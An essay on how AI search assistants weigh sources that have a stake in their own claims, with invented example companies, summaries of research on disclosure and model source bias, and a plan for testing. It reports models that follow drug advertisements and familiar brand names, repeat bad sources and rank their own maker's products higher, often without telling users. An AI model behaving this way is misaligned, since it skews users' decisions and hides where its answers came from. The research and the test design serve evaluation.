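The second answer also separates two questions that the first treats as one. The evidence that the plant is small today is fairly good, so "probably" is justified. Whether the process would work in a full-size plant is much less certain; the earlier estimates put the chance at 0.33 to 0.50. The assistant doesn't need to quote those numbers, which depend on guesses, but the user should be able to tell that the odds are no better than even.

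Suggesting that the user ask the company for an engineer's report is more helpful than saying "do your own research," because it tells them what to look for. A refusal to provide the report would also be informative.

If the user wants a short answer, the assistant can give the most important parts in one sentence: "Probably not, because the company's own filing describes a small demonstration plant, and I found no independent test of the process."

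### Saying no more than the evidence shows

When an assistant finds no independent source, it should write "I found no independent source" rather than "there is no independent source", because its search may have missed one. The assistant found the local newspaper's report on Halden Ridge only when it searched for the valley's name with "mine waste". Before that search, it could truthfully have written that it had found no independent report, but it would have been wrong to write that none existed. When a decision depends on whether an independent source exists, the assistant should also say where it looked, for example "I checked the permit register and the local press".

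"The company says" shows where a claim comes from and leaves open whether it is true. "The company falsely says" needs evidence that the claim is wrong, and "the company is lying" also needs evidence that the company knew it was wrong. The assistant has good evidence against the chief executive's "We are commercial today", so it can write that the company's filing doesn't support the statement. But it doesn't know what he meant by "commercial", which he may use for any plant that has sold some nickel.

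The assistant has no comparable evidence against the 91% figure, so it should simply attribute it to the company. The choice of verb can matter, because many readers take "claims" as a hint of doubt. If an assistant writes that Toyota "says" and Tarnwell "claims", it treats the smaller company as less honest without giving a reason.

An assistant can also insinuate fraud by presenting an ordinary fact as a warning. For example, it might write "Dunmarrow has almost no online presence, so proceed with caution," when nearly every three-person workshop has almost no online presence. Before offering a fact as a warning, the assistant should ask whether it would be just as likely for an honest business of that size. If so, the assistant can mention the fact but shouldn't present it as a reason for suspicion.

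A fairer version would be: "I found no press coverage, which is normal for a workshop this small. The testing laboratory confirmed that it certified this model for Dunmarrow, and two long-standing forum members describe repairs the firm made." This makes the evidence in Dunmarrow's favour as prominent as the missing coverage. If an assistant reports only what it couldn't confirm, it too is filtering the evidence the user sees.

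### When to say it

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave, offers a useful rule of thumb that an assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. OpenAI adds that this depends on how uncertain the assistant is and how much harm a wrong answer could cause.

An assistant can roughly combine the two by multiplying the chance that a claim is wrong by what the user would lose by relying on it. If Tarnwell's posted opening time has a 5% chance of being wrong and a wasted trip costs £10, the expected loss is 50p, which hardly justifies an extra sentence. If someone is about to put £5,000 into Halden Ridge and the process has a 50% chance of failing, the expected loss could be as much as £2,500. The stakes also depend on the user's plans, so if the user has a three-hour drive, it may be worth suggesting that they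 phone first to check the opening time.

Comparisons and forecasts are more likely to be wrong than prices and addresses, so they need a statement about their source much more often. Claims about health or safety usually need one too, because the user may not find out in time that they are wrong.

The assistant should judge separately for each claim how much of the evidence the subject wrote. A company may have plenty of independent coverage of its history and none of its product's safety. If a consumer magazine had tested Tarnwell's kit, the assistant could cite the magazine on the kit's accuracy without a warning, even though Tarnwell had written everything else.

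| Question | Evidence | What to say |
|---|---|---|
| When does Tarnwell's office open? | Its website | The time |
| How much does the kit cost? | Its website and an online shop | The price |
| Is it the most accurate kit on sale? | Its own comparison | The result, with a clause naming Tarnwell as the tester |
| Did a laboratory certify this stove? | The laboratory's confirmation | Yes, with the laboratory's name |
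| Can a baby drink the water if the kit finds no lead? | Tarnwell's accuracy figure | A full statement, before anything else |
| Should I buy Halden Ridge shares? | Mostly the company and people it paid | A full statement |

In a long conversation, the assistant needs to say this only once about each claim, unless the user later makes a bigger decision that relies on it.

### Why naming the interest is not enough

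Doctors and financial advisers often have to disclose conflicts of interest, and psychologists have studied whether this helps their patients and clients. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people generally don't discount biased advice as much as they should, even when they know about the conflict. They also reported that disclosure can make the advice more biased, because advisers feel they now have moral permission to exaggerate and a strategic reason to do it.

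Together, these effects can leave the listener worse off. Suppose an adviser who gains from a high guess overstates the value of a jar of coins by £4. After disclosing the interest, the adviser overstates it by £8, and the listener subtracts only £2 from the adviser's figure. The listener's guess is now £6 too high instead of £4.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, reports further experiments on the advisers' two motives. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy later gave advisers a reputation to protect. These advisers told clients about the values of several coin jars and had an interest in making one seem more valuable. Deck and Tracy concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

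Other laboratory experiments are more favourable to disclosure, suggesting that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge this conflicting evidence in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, but argue that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain co-wrote the original study and so has some stake in the dispute. But the argument fits Halden Ridge well, because a reader who learns that the company paid for an article still doesn't know whether anything in it is false.

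Only part of this research carries over to assistants. In the original setting, advisers disclosed their own conflicts and could change their advice in response. When an assistant discloses Tarnwell's interest, Tarnwell has already written its website and never hears about the conversation, so the disclosure doesn't encourage it to exaggerate. But if assistants cut every company's figures by the same fraction, companies could have a reason to inflate them, and honest ones would lose out. This is another reason to base the discount on the particular claim.

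The problem of insufficient discounting does carry over. Moore told a trade publication (*COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*) that people who rely on experts find it very hard to know what to make of a disclosed conflict of interest. A user who reads "Halden Ridge says it recovers 91% of the nickel" has the same difficulty. They could reasonably expect 91%, 85% or 50% from a full-size plant. The assistant doesn't know the right figure either, but it has read the filing and knows that the 91% came from a single month at a small plant. It can judge what that implies much better than the user can, so it should state its adjusted conclusion as well as the company's interest.

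### How links and signs of doubt affect users

Developers often rely on links to let users judge the evidence for themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested how well this works. They asked 308 Americans difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw right and wrong answers from an invented assistant called Theta, with or without an explanation and links to sources.

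| What came with Theta's wrong answer | People who gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| Links | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 82.8% |
| An explanation and links | 76.9% |

Links helped, but most people still accepted the wrong answer. The last row is closest to what a search assistant normally provides, and it is only slightly better than the bare answer. Links also made people more confident in their own answers, even when Theta was wrong.

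Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who open links may already be more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Most of the links also led to accurate, relevant pages. A user who opened the first few links about Halden Ridge would instead find copies of its press release and might come away more convinced.

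Contradictions in Theta's explanations seemed to make people more wary. In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes" but gave population figures that made Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these occurred naturally, so the difference could partly reflect the questions. Still, it suggests that an assistant should present the press releases alongside the filing, as the better answer about Halden Ridge does, instead of blending them into a single consistent account.

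Li and Aral's experiment was much larger, with 4,927 participants representative of US adults. Participants rated answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, mostly public policy. Reference links raised their trust, and invalid or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. This doesn't contradict the finding that links reduce mistakes, because Li and Aral asked how credible an answer seemed. A link can make an answer look more credible to everybody and also help the few who read the linked page correct their mistakes.

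The researchers also coloured parts of some answers to show how certain the model was. One version marked only uncertain passages, in orange, and another also marked confident ones, in green. Both versions reduced trust, with a larger drop for the orange-only version, and people spent less time examining coloured answers. If a vague sign of doubt makes people trust the whole answer less, it will harm honest subjects as well as dishonest ones.

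A provenance statement should do less damage, because it concerns one claim and gives a reason. But neither experiment tested one, and Li and Aral point out that results may differ for everyday uses such as product searches. A developer should therefore check whether users who read the statement doubt Tarnwell's accuracy figure but still believe its price.

### What developers ask of their models

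OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* doesn't mention this case, but its rule against lying by omission covers much of it. Under that rule, models shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. An assistant that knew eighteen pages all came from Halden Ridge and didn't tell the user would break this rule. The rule doesn't cover what is probably the more common failure, in which the assistant never traced the pages and so has nothing to withhold.

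OpenAI also asks for evidence from reliable sources on factual questions, and suggests phrases such as "If my sources are correct". Its sections on honesty and truth-seeking contain no rule about how far to trust what a subject writes about itself. They allow a qualifier either near the relevant passage or at the end of the answer, but a statement about where information came from is better placed near the passage.

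In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. The recommended answer attributes the explanation to reports and adds that neither company has officially confirmed it. OpenAI rejects one answer that states the motive as fact and another that dismisses everything as speculation. This is sensible for a question about Acme's intentions, which Acme knows best. But an assistant that applied the example to the accuracy of Tarnwell's kit might treat Tarnwell's official confirmation as settling the matter, even though Tarnwell made the claim.

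OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. That applies when somebody asks how Halden Ridge commercialised its process, because only the company's promotion supports the claim that it did. In a March 2026 article on its approach to the *Model Spec*, OpenAI also describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This commitment covers OpenAI's own interests, but not those of the companies whose pages a model reads.

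Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Its announcement says Anthropic prefers broad principles to specific rules because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty, speak frankly and treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. Those aims favour telling an investor where the money for the evidence came from. The announcement gives no rule for what a subject has written about itself, but it mentions supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, which could include one.

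Anthropic concedes that specific rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test. That is a good reason to have a specific rule here, since it is easier to test whether an answer gave a claim's source than whether it was frank. Both companies also caution that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.

### Tiresome warnings, extra work and refusals

Users get tired of caveats. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it announced fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the changes reflected user feedback. An assistant that attached a warning to every sentence about Tarnwell would annoy users and make the one important warning easy to miss.

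That is a good reason to omit the warning when the user asks for an opening time, but a weak one when the user asks about an investment. The assistant can also say where a claim comes from without sounding like it is giving a warning. "In its annual filing, the company describes a demonstration plant" gives the source as part of the answer and is only a few words longer than "according to multiple sources". The assistant can make room for those words by dropping the general disclaimer.

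Another complaint is that these statements shift work to the user. This is fair when an assistant tells people to verify everything themselves, since most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link. The assistant should therefore do every check it can before it answers. If Halden Ridge's audited accounts are online, it should read them and report the nickel revenue rather than suggest that the user look it up. It should leave the user only the checks it can't do, such as sending a water sample to a laboratory, and its conclusion should still be useful to someone who does none of them.

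When all the evidence is self-written, whether the assistant should answer depends on how likely it is to be right. OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer above no answer, and no answer above a hedged wrong answer. The second part of that ranking gives some support to people who would prefer the assistant to refuse. OpenAI doesn't say how much better or worse each outcome is, but if a hedged wrong answer does three times as much harm as a hedged right answer does good, the assistant should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Tarnwell's stated price easily passes that test.

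The assistant can attribute the 99% accuracy figure to Tarnwell and say that it found no independent test. That answer is correct even if the figure is wrong and the kit turns out to be poor.

Refusing would also favour companies that buy coverage. Halden Ridge has a paid newsletter, two interviews and seven reposts, so a careless assistant would mistake these for outside sources and answer the question. The same assistant would refuse to discuss an honest workshop that had only its own website.

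An assistant should still decline to give some conclusions. If the laboratory hasn't confirmed the certificate for Dunmarrow's stove, the assistant shouldn't tell the boat owner that the stove is safe to sleep beside. It can still tell them what the stove costs, how long Dunmarrow has filed accounts and which laboratory to ask.

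## How well tested models discount interested sources

An assistant can follow the steps described so far only if the language model behind it gives less weight to claims from a speaker who has something to gain. In simple tests, models discount a paid speaker's claims much as people do. They are far less reliable with real advertisements, and a familiar name can affect their choices even when it gives no information about the product.

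The most detailed tests are in a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores don't describe today's assistants. Because the researchers published their prompts, anyone can repeat the experiments on newer models.

### Advice and spied answers

One of the experiments was a guessing game. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more blue ones there are. The first player gets clear pictures, while the second gets cluttered pictures with the same answers. The second player makes a guess, sees a number from the first player, and can then change the guess. The number is sometimes advice, which the first player may have made up, and sometimes the first player's real answer, which the second player has "spied".

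A Halden Ridge press release is like the advice, while an internal email disclosed in a lawsuit is like the spied answer. The company wrote both, but it meant only the release to persuade investors.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards a spied answer than towards advice. Both models also moved further when the two players shared the reward than when the players competed for it. But the instructions, unlike most web pages, made clear which information might be dishonest. They told the second player that spying always revealed the first player's true guess and that advice did not have to be honest.

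When Wu and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before changing a guess, the models moved further towards the other player's answer. They moved more than 60% of the distance in three of the four conditions, while people had moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers. The researchers warn that reasoning may increase trust in what others say. But the models had more reason than people to defer to a player with a clearer picture, because their first guesses were right only 16% to 43% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

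### Friends, strangers and referral bonuses

Another experiment reused the recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine that Oktar and colleagues had shown to people. In the medical version, a doctor prescribes the drug Zorcidac after receiving up to $10,000 from its maker. The doctor may be someone the patient found online, a recommended doctor, a friend or the patient's mother.

Each model rated the recommended option from 0 to 100 for all 16 combinations of speaker and payment. In separate conversations, it rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much each payment would matter to the speaker. Wu and colleagues put these two sets of ratings into the λ formula, which predicts how far a rational listener would trust the recommendation. They then calculated the correlation between the predictions and the model's ratings of the option. A correlation of 1 means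 the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Correlation with the formula | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
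| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The four large models without built-in reasoning did best. They matched people's ratings even more closely than they matched the formula, perhaps because they had learned some of the shortcuts people use.

Half of the prompts addressed the model as the person who had received the recommendation, and the other half had it advise a user who had received one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 as the recipient and −0.14 as the adviser, which average to the 0.33 in the table. So as an assistant, it did not sensibly account for who was speaking or what they would earn.

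### Real sponsorships

For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took 300 randomly chosen sponsored segments from YouTube videos, in which the presenter is paid to praise a product. They removed the brand and product names from the transcripts so the models couldn't rely on what they already knew about them. This makes the test fairly similar to asking about an obscure company. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product's quality, the value of the deal to the channel, and the channel's concern for its viewers.

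The correlation with the formula almost disappeared. Across twelve combinations of model and prompt, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

The researchers then added one sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to the channel's "intentions and incentives". The correlation rose in all twelve combinations, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. The average rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The best result was 0.31, from GPT-4o when it advised a user and answered without reasoning first. Other added sentences, including one about bias, helped less.

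Models seemed to do worse with long transcripts. Even with the extra sentence, GPT-4o's correlation in one set-up was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero for the longest quarter. The correlation was higher for the shortest quarter in ten of the twelve comparisons and zero for both quarters in the other two. Each quarter contains only 75 transcripts, so any single correlation could be off by 0.2 by chance, but the pattern is fairly consistent. If it also holds for web pages, it is a problem for assistants, which often read twenty pages before they answer.

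### What the correlations leave out

A high correlation shows that a model's ratings are consistent with its stated trust in the speaker, but the ratings can still be wrong. Suppose a model reports full trust in the newsletter that Halden Ridge paid $30,000, despite the fee, and rates the shares as excellent. Those answers are consistent, but a user who relies on them could lose money.

Correlation also doesn't measure how large the discount is. Suppose the formula predicts a rating of 80 for a credit card recommended by a friend, 50 for one recommended by a neighbour and 20 for one recommended by a stranger with a $1,000 bonus. A model that answers 95, 90 and 85 has a correlation of exactly 1 because its ratings fall in equal steps, as the formula's do, even though it barely discounts the stranger's recommendation.

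A low correlation doesn't prove gullibility either, because the formula doesn't account for the possibility that a presenter described a product in enough detail for a model to judge it on its merits. Wu and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the models were responding to signs of the speaker's competence.

The sponsorship test would also have produced lower correlations from an equally careful model. In the credit card questions, the speakers ranged from a romantic partner with no bonus to a stranger with a $1,000 bonus, and the model rated all 16 in one conversation, where the contrasts were obvious. In the sponsorship test, every speaker was a paid YouTuber, and the researchers asked each question only once, in its own conversation. When trust and incentives vary so little, random noise can hide a real effect. But an assistant asked about Tarnwell also considers one company at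 a time, so the lower correlations are probably closer to what its users get.

### Recognising a bad source and ignoring it

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined the more basic skill of ignoring sources that nobody should rely on. For *The SMeL Test* (SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy), they had GPT-4o write documents in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica, The New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan fiction site, plus unattributed conspiratorial rants. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so a model could learn about these subjects only from the documents. In one example, the encyclopedia entry gives a disability institute's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a fan fiction story remembers it as $9.5 billion.

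The test has three tasks. In the first, the model gets a factual question and a single untrustworthy document that answers it, and it should decline to answer. In the second, a good source and a bad one contradict each other, and the model should follow the good one. In the third, the model writes a summary from both kinds of source and should leave out anything found only in the bad ones. Each document has a web address, and the researchers mixed in irrelevant pages to imitate real search results. They prompted the models to judge the quality of the sources and discard the bad ones.

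The tested models included GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models, all from 2025 or earlier. The hardest task was declining to answer when no good source was present. Every model failed it more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy document's answer in nearly every case. They did much better when a good source was included, so they could evidently tell the difference. Every model could also identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked directly.

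This is worrying for obscure subjects, because an assistant often has only one poor page about them and nothing to compare it with. A model may classify the page as poor and still repeat it. Larger models weren't reliably better. Gemma 3 did about as well with 4 billion parameters as with 27 billion on most of the test.

The researchers also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a small contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of somebody's shirt. Models generally did worse on these than on the invented documents. Both articles in a pair read like news, so their sources are harder to tell apart than Britannica and 4chan. Recognising Halden Ridge's educational-looking site, Nickel Explained, as an interested source would be at least as hard.

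The SMeL Test rewards a model for rejecting a bad source completely. A high score therefore wouldn't show that the model can trust the price listed on Tarnwell's page while doubting the page's claims about the kit's accuracy.

### Why reasoning helped in only one of the tests

Models that reason before answering did better than others on the SMeL Test. The small reasoning model o3-mini, for instance, beat GPT-4o on that test, but it did worse than GPT-4o in the experiment with referral bonuses.

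Part of the explanation may be technical. Wu and colleagues limited reasoning models to 750 tokens of output, which may have cut some off before they finished. To save money, they also ran these models 10 times per question, compared with 40 for most others and 80 for GPT-4o. Averages over fewer runs are noisier, which lowers the correlation.

Neither problem explains DeepSeek-R1's result, because the technical limits were the same in both roles and it did well in one of them. Something about advising a user made it disregard the speaker's motives. It may have focused on the user's decision and on what makes a good credit card. For o1 and o3-mini, the gap between the two roles was only about 0.1, so the technical limits could account for more of their low scores.

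The tasks also reward different things. The SMeL prompts told models to assess their sources, and a reasoning model can write "this is fan fiction" and then act on it. Ahdritz and Kleiman think this is why reasoning helped, though these models sometimes copied a claim while warning against it in their reasoning. The credit card questions mentioned the bonus but didn't tell models to assess the speaker. They also had no right answer, so a model whose reasoning led it to a good point outside the formula would have scored lower for it.

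So a developer shouldn't assume a reasoning model will discount a company's claims unless told to. An instruction to consider who wrote each source is easy to add, and it is the main thing the SMeL prompts and the improved sponsorship prompts have in common.

### Preferences for familiar names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4, on pairs of news stories, research papers or product offers that had the same meaning but were attributed to different sources. The models still favoured some sources over others, and the larger ones had stronger preferences.

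Some of this is reasonable. Models chose a paper labeled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% of the time for computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy far more often for electronics than for groceries. Other results are hard to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% of the time under its social media handle. The model apparently responded to the wording of the name, which anyone can imitate.

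Khan and colleagues also asked the models directly which sources they preferred, and their answers often didn't match their choices. Asking an assistant whether it trusts press releases is therefore a poor way to find out. Instructing the models to disregard the source mostly failed.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families two tables that disagreed about one fact, each attributed to a different source. They invented the sources, such as a local newspaper, a government registry and the social media user @GrantedMortal7505, so that the reputations of real outlets would not affect the results. The models generally favoured the government, then the newspaper, then individuals. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

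For a question about Tarnwell, this ordering would rank a newspaper's copy of the press release above the account of the homeowner who had used the kit. It could also favour a press release on the SEC's website, because a model might treat it as a government statement.

The models' ranking of sources reversed when a figure was repeated. All 13 favoured a social media figure over the government's when two users gave it in separate tables. They did so even when both tables came from the same user, so they were responding to repeated text rather than to additional sources. This is the same mistake as counting Halden Ridge's seven reposts as seven sources. On average, a second table from the same user shifted the models' preference by 30 points, compared with 34 for one from a different user. Listing both users above a single table shifted it by only 6.

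Schuster and colleagues found that a warning against repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original order. They got better results by training the small model Gemma 3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and prompting it to consider credibility. This cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while the model kept most of its original preferences. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning, so an assistant that can think about its sources first may do better.

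### The October 2026 field study

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, looked for the same preferences in real web searches by newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They gave twelve models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. Each model searched the web and chose from the results. A separate model, which couldn't see where a result came from, judged which of the user's requirements it met. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position.

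All twelve models preferred some sites and avoided others. All of them favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues compared pairs of results in which one met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only the cases where the model chose exactly one. The models typically chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site, 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

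To check that the name itself mattered, the researchers swapped the sites' names between two equally good results and kept the titles and descriptions the same. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often five of the models chose a result when it carried a preferred site's name.

| Model | Products | Hotels | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27 | 20 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 39 | 13 | 14 |
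| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 27 | 12 | 10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26 | 13 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 15 | 21 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except Gemini's for hotels.

The preference may start as a reasonable lesson from training. The models tended to prefer sites whose results met more requirements, so a site's name is a rough guide to quality. Song and colleagues reproduced the effect with made-up shops such as Kelto and Varnis. They trained three small models on pairs of products in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. When the models later chose between equally good products, they picked that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time. After training on pairs where each shop had the better product equally often, they picked that shop's product about half the time. The same balanced training almost removed an existing preference for Amazon.

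Missing information makes the preference stronger. When a result gave no price, models sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop on the grounds that it was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preferred shop's share in all five models tested, by between 3 and 28 points. Telling the models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices made almost no difference. Telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap did reduce the preference, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be false.

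An honest small seller can apply the price remedy on its own. If Tarnwell publishes its price, its test method and the metals its kit detects, a model has fewer gaps to fill with assumptions about bigger brands.

### A labelled drug advertisement

In November 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether models discount clearly labelled advertisements. Their paper in The Lancet Digital Health is *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that they gave twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 medical cases written by physicians. Sometimes a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement came immediately before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it.

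The average covers large differences between companies. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*, Jeannot (2026) reports results for the versions available in February 2026. The advertisement raised the rate at which models chose the drug by more than 20 points in all three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's. It had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6.

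In four combinations of model and case, the advertisement moved the choice from 0% to 100%. The options were often all medically acceptable, and a slight influence can settle every close decision the same way, as it did in Chu and Hou's skincare experiment. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs.

Models mentioned the advertisement to the user in 29.9% of free-text answers, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers. Some of that gap is natural, since anyone who recommends a drug will give reasons in its favour. But the models' stated confidence didn't change, so it gave users no hint that the advertisement had affected the choice.

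The comparison shows that advertisements influence many models, but it doesn't show how much the models discounted them. If the same text, presented as a neutral summary, had raised the choice of the drug by 25 points, the advertisement label would have cut the text's influence about in half. If the neutral version had also raised it by about 13 points, the label would have made no difference.

Well-known drugs are also an easy case in one respect, because a model's training data contains a great deal about them. It contains nothing comparable for checking Tarnwell's description of its own kit, so promotion might have more effect there. On the other hand, the researchers put the advertisement directly into the prompt, while an assistant usually finds a company's page among many other search results.

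### A source's name or its stake

These experiments suggest that models respond to both a source's name and its stake, but need the stake spelled out. In the credit card questions, the prompt stated the exact bonus and left the speakers unnamed, and the large models discounted the speakers sensibly. In the sponsorship transcripts, the models had to work out what the payment implied, and most of the effect disappeared.

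A model can recognise a name without working out what its owner stands to gain. Booking.com and Expedia both earn money when somebody books a room, yet many models favour one and avoid the other, so a difference in stake is unlikely to explain the preference. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a similar result from a study in Nature Health. Five leading models favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient, although the makers of both want to sell their products. In a simulation, the models' choices would have made treatment considerably more expensive.

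The effects of a source's name and its stake can be hard to separate, because a model may infer something about the source's interests from its name. A model could favour a newspaper over an anonymous user because it has learned that newspapers employ editors, or because newspapers appear more often in respectable text. Song and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, changed the name but not the stake, while Wu and colleagues changed the stake without using names. Those designs can't show which source a model would believe if a famous company praised itself and an unknown customer disagreed.

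### When the interested party runs the assistant

Sometimes the company behind the assistant has a stake in the answer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. It reports that a user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect of sponsorship in every model. The paper makes an exception for harmful sponsored products, which it says need a policy response because educating users doesn't solve the problem. The remedy also works only if users know to ask.

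The assistant's maker may also be one of the companies the user is asking about. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by asking them to rank AI products for coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning and other uses, then comparing the rankings with the products' benchmark scores. Models from all three companies placed their own maker's products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified. OpenAI's models favoured their maker the most.

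A shift of 0.2 positions is equivalent to moving the maker's product up one place in one of every five rankings. That is small, and benchmarks are an imperfect standard because a product can be better or worse in daily use than its scores suggest. A model may also favour its maker's products because its training data contained more about them. Whatever the cause, somebody choosing between products gets a skewed ranking, so an assistant that recommends its own maker's product should mention the connection, just as it would mention Tarnwell's interest if Tarnwell had ranked its own kit first.

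## How to build a test of this behaviour

A good test of whether an assistant weighs sources properly changes one fact about the sources, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Reading a few answers isn't enough, because a cautious answer about Tarnwell may come from careful tracing of sources or from a habit of doubting small companies. A small team can afford such a test. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, put nearly 3,000 short evidence puzzles to four commercial models for $99.45, though full web pages would cost more because developers charge by the length of the text.

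### Matched sets of pages

The team invents about 200 small companies, products and organisations, so that no model can answer from what it learned in training. It writes a packet of pages about each one, then makes several versions of the packet. For a water-testing kit, the versions could be:

| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| Author of a test report | The maker's own laboratory, or an independent one |
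| Copies of the maker's press release | 1, 5 or 20 |
| Number of independent tests | 1 or 5 |
| Payment | A favourable magazine article without a payment notice, or with one |
| Expected source | A certification body's public list that includes the kit, or one that doesn't |

In the first row, both authors are laboratories with the same equipment, and the report's text is identical. Replacing the maker with a famous consumer magazine would change the author's skill and reputation as well as its interest in the result, so nobody could tell which change had affected the answer.

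The copies need clues to their origin, such as a shared wrong date or the name of a press-release service in the byline. Without clues, the test item has no right answer. Suppose each report is right 80% of the time and the claim is initially as likely to be true as false. Two agreeing reports raise the probability that it is true to 94% if they are independent, but only to 80% if one is a copy of the other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule can be right in both cases if the reports look the same.

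An assistant's confidence should rise with five independent tests, but not with five copies of one. An assistant that ignored the number of sources would pass on the copies and fail on the independent tests. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, built a similar contrast with 48 pairs of fictional products. Four short texts in different genres either restated one campaign brief or reported separate laboratory, panel, endurance and service data. The researchers hid the authors' identities from the models, so their set can't test whether a model traces authorship. But they matched the length of the texts and reversed their order in half of the trials, and both precautions are worth copying.

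A packet with twenty copies is longer than a packet with one, and length may affect the result, so the team should pad the shorter packet with unrelated pages. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* reports an experiment with invented people in which a small model, Llama 3.2, accepted 71% of false claims after three identical reports, but 40% when the same three reports appeared among seven unrelated ones. Acceptance also did not rise steadily with the number of copies. It was 6% after one report and 44% after ten, so a test that skipped the middle numbers would have missed the peak at three.

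### What to measure

The team asks about each packet in two separate conversations, once as an ordinary user would and once for the probability that the claim is true. The conversations are separate because asking for a number might make the assistant think harder about its sources than it would for a user.

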